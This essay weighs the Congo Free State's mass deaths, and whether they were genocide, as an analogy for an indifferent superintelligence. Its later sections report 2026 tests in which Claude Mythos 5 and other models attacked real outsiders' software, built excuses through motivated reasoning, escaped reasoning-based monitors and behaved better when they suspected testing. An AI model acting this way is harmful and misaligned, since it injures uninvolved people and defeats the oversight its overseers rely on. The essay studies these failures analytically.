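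Some company managers were equally frank. Émile Lemery ran the Lomami Company, whose concession lay east of Abir's. In May 1903 he wrote to an acquaintance that the thirteen or fourteen tonnes his company was producing were "rubber stinking of blood" and that the work had to be done with rifles. He knew about the violence but expressed no intention of stopping in the letter. Anversoise's managers in Europe wrote to Lothaire in 1899 recommending that he bribe the district commissioner, who was supposed to restrain the company.

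Junior men had less say. Plasman attributes the atrocities less to greed than to local commanders who abused their power and subordinates who obeyed them, until violence became an ordinary part of the job. He relies on the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, whose Stanford prison experiment of 1971 had students play guards and prisoners. The experiment is weak support because later researchers found that its organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. The evidence from the Congo is stronger, and it shows that officials had some choice. The papers of two senior officials, Alphonse Cabra and Paul Le Marinel, and of a minor employee named Harry Bombeeck describe working with local people in ways that profited both sides.

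The sentries left almost no writing, and Roes considers them understudied. Some came from groups that already dominated their neighbours, and others joined to avoid becoming victims themselves. Villagers' fear made it easier for the sentries to take what they wanted. After villagers began to spear them, some sentries must have killed for revenge, which means they wanted particular people dead. All of them must have known about the killing.

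### The need for workers

The best evidence that the regime did not aim to exterminate people is that it depended on the labour of those it was killing. Hochschild argues that Leopold's men, like the slave dealers who had raided Africa before them, were looking for labour, and that the deaths of millions were incidental to them. The Congolese historian Georges Nzongola-Ntalaja accepts a death toll on the scale of the Holocaust but does not consider the deaths genocide in the strict sense. Van Reybrouck calls the killing a slaughter on a staggering scale but sees it as the by-product of a greedy policy, not a planned destruction of any people.

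Writers often illustrate the point with a remark attributed to the king. He supposedly said that cutting off hands was idiotic, and that he would cut off all the rest, but hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. Many recent accounts take the remark from a 1999 newspaper article, published ninety years after his death. Hochschild traces it to the recollection of one of Leopold's military aides, who said the king was reacting to a cartoon that showed him slicing off hands with a sword. The remark is therefore a spoken joke that somebody else wrote down, so the wording may not be exact.

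If Leopold did make the remark, he objected to mutilation because it wasted labour, and he joked about the other limbs. Both the objection and the joke fit a man who valued the Congolese for their work and little else. Even without the remark, the actions of Leopold and his officials show that they did not want the population to disappear. The Governor-General asked for more taxpayers in his circulars, soldiers chased refugees to bring them back, and Leopold paid for research into sleeping sickness partly to preserve his workforce.

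The regime could kill so many of the labourers it depended on without wanting them dead because its need for workers protected the population as a whole much better than it protected any individual. A commissioner responsible for a hundred villages could destroy one and expect the others to deliver more. An agent due to depart in two years could work people to death and leave his successor without rubber collectors.

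### Cruelty without any use

Some violence served neither production nor terror. E. J. Glave, an English traveller who crossed the country in the mid-1890s, reported that Captain Léon Rom had decorated a flower bed in front of his house at Stanley Falls with 21 human heads. Survivors told missionaries that officers and soldiers had forced young men to rape or kill their own mothers and sisters. A junior officer described a village raid in which his commander ordered the men's heads hung on the palisade and the women and children hung there in the shape of a cross.

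Rom may have displayed heads around his flower bed to frighten the neighbours, although a garden is an unlikely place for a warning. The forced rapes are much harder to explain as a way of getting rubber. They look more like the abuse of unchecked power that Roes describes. These men enjoyed the suffering or felt powerful because of it, so they were not indifferent to it.

This is an exception to the thesis, and it meets half of the definition of hatred, since these men wanted suffering for its own sake. But they seem to have wanted it for anyone within reach. There is little sign that they hoped to rid the Congo of its inhabitants, and nobody paid or promoted them for cruelty as such. The regime contributed to these crimes by giving such men rifles and almost never punishing them.

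### Racism

Racism was present in all these groups, in different forms. In 1887 Albert Thys, a businessman and adviser whom the king had asked to look into the administration, wrote home about a blacksmith from Liège who scolded his Bangala apprentice for not understanding Walloon, the dialect of southern Belgium. The smith's sense of superiority was ridiculous, but he was teaching the boy a trade. Other Europeans described Africans as dirty brutes and beasts of burden. Roes finds contempt and "intense hatred" in their letters and diaries, but also some favourable opinions and a number of close relationships.

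Racist beliefs helped the regime justify its abuses. Officials who thought Africans were lazy could present forced labour as education, and those who thought them savage could defend punishments that would have been unacceptable in Europe. The idea of a "civilising mission" made the deaths seem an acceptable sacrifice. Outsiders shared some of these assumptions. The British consul Pickersgill, who reported on the Free State before Casement, condemned forced labour but doubted that anyone could build a peaceful state in Central Africa without violence.

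An official who accepted deaths as necessary for progress had considered them, but he gave them little weight and bore none of the harm himself. The courts did something similar when they gave Europeans light sentences for crimes against Africans. The Stokes case shows that European lives were valued more highly. When Lothaire hanged Stokes, a British-born trader, without a proper trial, two governments protested and the Free State suffered its first serious diplomatic shock. Fiévez had killed a hundred people over food deliveries without provoking a comparable reaction.

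The regime's indifference was selective. Leopold valued European lives, but he and his officials gave African lives little weight because they had learned to rank people by race. It is therefore a mistake to use "indifference" to mean that race played no part.

Whether this kind of racism is a form of hatred depends on what the racist wants. A man can despise people and still need them alive, as slave owners generally did. Racists who felt this contempt saw Africans as people they could use, and usually exploited them. When Africans refused to be used, the contempt could turn into a wish to destroy them, as Jacques's letter shows.

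African perpetrators had their own ways of ranking people. Roes cites the historian Jean-Luc Vellut on the Waungwana, Muslims from the eastern trading networks, who despised the non-Muslims they called Washenzi and treated them brutally. This division was religious, and in a few cases a victim could cross it by converting, whereas no African could cross the racial line that Europeans drew.

### The dispute over genocide

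The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of several listed acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. The acts include killing members of the group, causing them serious harm and forcibly transferring their children. The Free State's agents committed several of the listed acts, and the child colonies come close to the forcible transfer of children. The dispute is over whether there was special intent, meaning the intent to destroy a group as such.

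Robert Weisbord, an American historian, argued in 2003 that the Free State qualifies as a case of genocide because an attempt to eliminate only part of a people is enough. The law does not require an attempt to kill everyone, but it does require an intent to destroy at least part of the group, and the need for workers counts against that intent. The political scientist Adam Jones also uses the term for the Congo, and Lemkin himself treated the Free State as an example in an unpublished study. *Conclusions générales* dismisses that study as little more than a paraphrase of Conan Doyle's campaigning book.

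The same chapter finds Lemkin's general thinking more useful. On this reading, intent in a colony can consist of setting up a policy, such as rubber extraction, without considering its effect on the population. Plasman concludes that the Free State did not try to exterminate anyone in the sense of the Convention, but that some of its officials and agents behaved genocidally. The historian Mark Levene goes further and treats the absence of a plan to exterminate as a common feature of colonial genocides of the period. Other scholars speak of "developmental genocide", the destruction of people who stand in the way of economic development.

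These definitions of genocide would include the Congo because they count indifference as a kind of intent. Anyone who accepts them can agree with Hochschild about every fact and still disagree with him about whether to call it genocide. The drawback is that the word then no longer distinguishes a government that destroys people on purpose from one that destroys them while pursuing something else.

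A wish for profit does not rule out genocide, though defenders of the regime sometimes suppose it does. In 2001 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held, in the case of Goran Jelisić, that a person can have a personal motive such as money and still have the special intent that genocide requires. A company that wiped out a people to take its land would be guilty even if nobody in the company disliked them. Leopold's concessions fall outside the definition because the companies needed the people as well as the land.

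Jacques is the hardest case under this rule. His motive was to protect rubber vines, but he was ready to destroy a whole community to do so. If he had carried out the threat, a court would have had to decide whether he meant to destroy the people of Inongo as a group, and whether they were a large enough part of a protected group for the Convention to apply. The letter does not show that the threat was policy in Brussels.

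The German campaign against the Herero in South West Africa, now Namibia, left clearer evidence of intent than the Congo rubber trade did. In August 1904 General Lothar von Trotha defeated the Herero, who had risen against German rule, and his troops drove them into the Omaheke desert and kept them from the waterholes. On 2 October he proclaimed that his men would shoot every Herero within the German borders, armed or unarmed, and that he would no longer take in women and children. Two days later he wrote to his superiors that the nation "as such" should be annihilated.

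The colony needed Herero labour as well. Its governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed their destruction partly because German settlers depended on them as herdsmen and workers. Trotha ordered it regardless. Berlin cancelled the order in December, after thousands had died of thirst, and the army then put the survivors into camps and made them work. A colony's need for labour therefore does not prove that its rulers did not want to exterminate, because Trotha was willing to lose that labour. In the Free State, no known order from Leopold or his ministers resembles Trotha's, and the instruction they repeated year after year was to bring in more rubber.

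## What the case shows about an indifferent AI

Leopold's instructions were to collect rubber, and most of the deaths happened because the men who passed them on gave little weight to what the work would do to the Congolese. Some researchers fear an advanced AI for much the same reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a powerful enough AI could kill people without malice, because they were in the way of its goal or it had a use for them.

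### The argument from indifference

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) sets out the standard version of this argument in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, then disputes its conclusion. Companies want AI systems that can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, because such systems save work. But nobody can yet ensure that a system has the goal its makers intended, so companies may end up with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users want.

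An AI system is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and controls more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI meant to clean a factory, for example, does better if it stockpiles supplies, even if nobody instructed it to. People have little chance of stopping a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans, from taking what it needs.

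The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It has no hostility toward the people it kills, but it kills them because it can use the metal in their cars and bridges and because they would switch it off if they could.

Bostrom's paperclip maker is an optimizer that gives people no weight, whereas Leopold seems to have given the deaths some weight, though less than revenue. Critics of the argument can therefore ask whether real AI systems would be as indifferent as the paperclip maker. They can also ask, as Thompson does, whether taking everything would be the best way for an indifferent system to achieve its goal.

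### Colonial history in writing about AI

Writers on AI mostly use colonial history to show how a small, capable group can take power from a much larger one, usually citing Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and the East India Company. When they discuss Africa, they tend to treat the division of the continent as a single event. European governments drew borders among themselves and took labour and raw materials with little regard for the people who lived there, and a misaligned AI might treat all of humanity the same way.

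Few of these writers discuss the Free State itself, which is a pity because the general comparison shows only that the stronger side got its way. It does not explain how a government's wish for income led to a child's death in a particular village. Historians of the Free State can trace those steps, from the demand in Brussels to the quota, and from the quota to the fields that nobody cleared.

Writers also choose cases for lists of conquests because the weaker side lost badly, so the lists cannot show how often a stronger party takes everything it can. Anyone who uses Leopold as a warning about AI should also count as evidence the traders in the Portuguese Congo, just across the border from the Free State, who got plenty of rubber by paying well for it.

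### Two separate claims

The comparison mixes up two claims. The Free State strongly supports the first, that people can die in enormous numbers without anyone hating them. Even on the lowest estimate, the population fell by about a million, and famine, infection and a fall in births account for much of the loss. Some officers did enjoy cruelty, and racism made the indifference easier. But even without the sadistic officers, the men gathering rubber for Abir would still have spent most of each fortnight in the forest while their families went short of food.

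The other claim is that an AI would behave like this. The history of the Free State cannot establish that, because everyone who ran it was human. The Europeans in the Congo had learned to rank people by race, and many of them earned a commission on rubber. An AI need not have that prejudice or that incentive, and its makers try to train it to avoid harming people. The indifference of people who were capable of sympathy therefore does not show that a machine without sympathy would be worse. Evidence about whether the training works has to come from studying AI systems.

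### What AI models did in 2026

Some of that evidence comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, could break into a simulated computer network. The test also gave the model access to the real internet, and Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

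The incident caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, and that the tests ran without the cyber safeguards the company builds into its general-release models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in simulation to see what would stop it. They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 the model continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task.

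When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 carried on in only three of 25 runs. It responded far more to an order than to learning that the attack would hurt someone. This is close to the indifference of Leopold's officials, because the model could state the harm and still act without giving it any weight. But Mythos 5 usually obeyed the instruction, whereas Leopold's agents routinely ignored humane orders that would have cost them money.

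A perfectly indifferent system would not need excuses, but Mythos 5 produced many. It often concluded that the maintainer was not a real person, for instance because the project used AI coding tools, as many real projects do. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, and called this "motivated reasoning". Free State officials had done something comparable when they recorded the old quotas as the equivalent of forty hours' work. The excuses suggest that Mythos 5's training had given some weight to avoiding harm to real people, although a model's written reasons may not show what drives its behaviour.

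Anthropic had reached similar conclusions in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covered four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that their instructions described as simulations. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. The model had also looked for money to pay an expense that came up, a small example of seeking resources for the sake of a task.

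Anthropic found that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased, but it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what they had done. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, though unambiguous evidence made it stop. This partly conflicts with the AISI result, but the two investigations concerned different incidents, and the model may have found the evidence in one easier to explain away. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed this. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

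Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Maker | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
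| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and when they held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 more often gave up because of practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

OpenAI's models got worse, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were genuine.

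The improvement at Anthropic is also uncertain. Its newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the models had become safer or had recognised the test. Anthropic's own simulation of its Mythos 5 incident showed a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent, each time after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

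All of these tests asked a model to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Attacking a stranger's software project to finish an exercise is also far less serious than killing people for their resources. But indifference in AI is no longer only a prediction, because researchers have watched a model pursue a task in a way that would hurt a stranger, even though it could identify that harm when asked.

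### Workers and obstacles

Leopold needed Congolese labour, which gave Free State officials a reason to keep the population as a whole from disappearing. A superintelligence with machines to do its work might have no such reason, and this difference mostly makes it more dangerous.

The same need also led to most of the coercion, including the hostage-taking and the pursuit of refugees. A self-sufficient AI would have no motive for either. It might leave people alone for years, until it wanted the land they farmed or the electricity they used.

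The Free State is a poor precedent for that danger. Colonial Australia is closer, because settlers there generally wanted the land more than the labour of the Aboriginal people living on it. The Free State is more relevant to an AI that still depends on human work, at least for a time.

### Thompson's self-interested superintelligence

Thompson thinks an indifferent AI would often limit what it took. In his model, the AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc for its paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it.

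If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it, the AI expects punishment and buys what it wants instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can take their skills and equipment to a rival that steals less, so an AI that wants them to stay has a reason to take only part of what they produce.

People may also have nowhere to go. Thompson argues that a single dominant AI would still have what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest", because the AI's future income would depend on how much people went on producing. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later year once people have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets every year if it only taxes them. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a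 unit of zinc next year compared with a unit today. Taxing for ever is worth *T* ÷ (1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs* ÷ (1 − *δ*). The AI prefers to tax if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the future zinc it would lose by stealing, and the right side is what it would gain immediately. The table uses invented figures, with *S* at 100, *T* at 60 and *s* at 20.

| Value of next year's zinc (*δ*) | Total value of taxing | Total value of taking everything |
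|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 109 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, which it will do if it does not mind waiting for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

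The AI in his model might enslave everyone. But he argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, education and medical care if these raised output over the long run, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty.

### The model and the Free State

All three of Thompson's conditions held on the Maringa: the courts were out of reach, soldiers brought back people who fled, and agents left after a few years. The model would predict ruin there, which is what happened. In that sense the Free State supports Thompson's reasoning, but it gives less support to his optimism, because the regime itself created much of this situation.

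Abir usually relied on travel permits and armed pursuit to keep people from crossing into the French Congo, whereas Thompson's argument implies that it should have lowered its demands. A power strong enough to ignore a court may well be strong enough to close a border too, so punishment and escape, which Thompson treats as separate protections, may fail together. Flight also helps only if the neighbours are milder, and some French concessions used much the same methods as Leopold's.

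Punishment worked poorly in the Congo partly because the villagers suffered the theft while governments in Europe had the power to restrain Leopold. Thompson's model leaves this out by treating humanity as a single player that both suffers the theft and decides whether to accept further losses to punish it. Confronting Leopold strained Britain's diplomatic relations, whereas doing nothing did Britain very little harm. The villagers could punish the company only by spearing sentries, and they risked massacre if they did.

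Leopold and his companies had reason to be patient, but the agents who set the quotas did not. Leopold owned the state, and Abir held its concession for thirty years, so both had a long-term interest in living villagers and healthy vines. As a rough calculation, suppose an owner values each year's rubber at 95 per cent of the previous year's. Taking the maximum for six years, about as long as Abir's boom lasted, and nothing afterwards is worth the same to him as taking a third of the maximum for all thirty years. Restraint would therefore have been more profitable if the forest could have supplied more than a third of peak output indefinitely. An agent on a three-year contract, however, always gained more by taking the maximum.

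Leopold also had reasons to hurry, such as the 1900 deadline attached to his Belgian loan. His case suggests that patience depends on circumstances as well as lifespan. A superintelligence might live forever and still hurry if it feared a rival, could use resources now to gain many more later, or expected a newer system to replace it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by October AISI had published results for its successor.

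Even a patient owner will plunder something that is about to lose its value. By 1913 Asian plantations had made wild African rubber hard to sell, so rubber that Abir had left in the forest would have earned little. Human labour could lose its value to an AI too. Thompson replies that an AI would gain by leaving zinc production to people, even if it could do the work better, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. But that gain protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than the land, food and energy that keep them alive.

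The Free State counts most strongly against Thompson's idea that people can protect themselves by refusing to produce. He writes that an AI cannot steal what does not yet exist. Villagers on the Lopori had no stocks of rubber to steal, but sentries held the collectors' wives hostage until the collectors produced some. The model does not cover this, because its AI can take goods but not hostages.

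Thompson bases this part of the model on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Producers there could make robbery unprofitable by keeping little in store. A few decades later, company agents in the Kasai also paid in advance, by forcing goods on men who then owed rubber for them. Advance payment benefits both sides only if people can refuse it.

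There is some evidence of the self-interested care that Thompson expects from a slave-owner, such as Leopold's support for research into sleeping sickness, but that care came late. An encompassing interest may eventually lead a ruler to look after his workers, but a great many can die before then.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people have. It would have no reason to rob them, but its factories might poison them. He suggests that people could bribe it to pollute less if an agreement were easy enough to draw up and enforce. But if the AI is really self-sufficient, people would have little to offer it.

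### Violence without agents and sentries

Thompson assumes that his superintelligence can control any lesser systems it uses. He contrasts this with the economist Joshua Gans's suggestion that a paperclip-making AI might choose not to seize everything because it could not trust the AIs it sent to do it. Leopold had the same problem with the people he used. Soldiers, for example, cut off hands to account for missing cartridges, which did not increase his income.

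An AI that carried out its own plans would have no employees with private grudges, so it would probably commit less pointless cruelty, such as flogging children for laughing. It would also waste less, and a better-run Free State would have kept more of its collectors alive. In this respect, an AI that needed workers might cause less suffering than the Free State did.

Word of the abuses in Leopold's system got out because human beings worked in it, and some of them objected. A Governor-General resigned, a magistrate protested about the floggings, soldiers mutinied, and E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, started a campaign. If an AI wanted people out of the way, its copies might all share that goal, and none would have a conscience of its own that led it to object.

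Some of the old difficulty could return if AI systems learn to care about whatever earns them a reward. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on what they call indirect evidence, that training favoured models that reached convenient conclusions because this let them finish their tasks. Paying agents a commission similarly favoured those who did not ask how the rubber had been collected. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

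### Who could step in

The AI case is worse than the Free State because the Congolese had sympathisers with power over Leopold. A slow reform campaign helped to take the country from him. If a superintelligence became stronger than every government, all of humanity would be in the villagers' position, with no parliament elsewhere to petition. Rival AIs might restrain it for reasons of their own, as Thompson hopes, but they might care no more about people than it did.

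The comparison does not yet apply to existing AI systems, because people have much more control over them than the Belgian parliament ever had over Leopold's rule in the Congo. Their makers can withdraw or retrain them, and governments can test them before release. People can also give a model the same decision 25 times with one fact changed, or replace it within months with a version that behaves better, neither of which was possible with Leopold.

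That control depends on finding out what the models are doing. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents it had investigated. The systems that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Morel avoided this mistake with the Free State by trusting shipping records over official explanations.

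Knowing that someone is watching can also change behaviour and nothing else. The Free State seems to have prosecuted violent agents mainly near Protestant missions, so an inspector who saw only those districts would have judged the regime too favourably. Researchers face a similar problem when a model behaves well while suspecting that it is being tested, because its good behaviour does not show how it would act if it thought nobody was watching.
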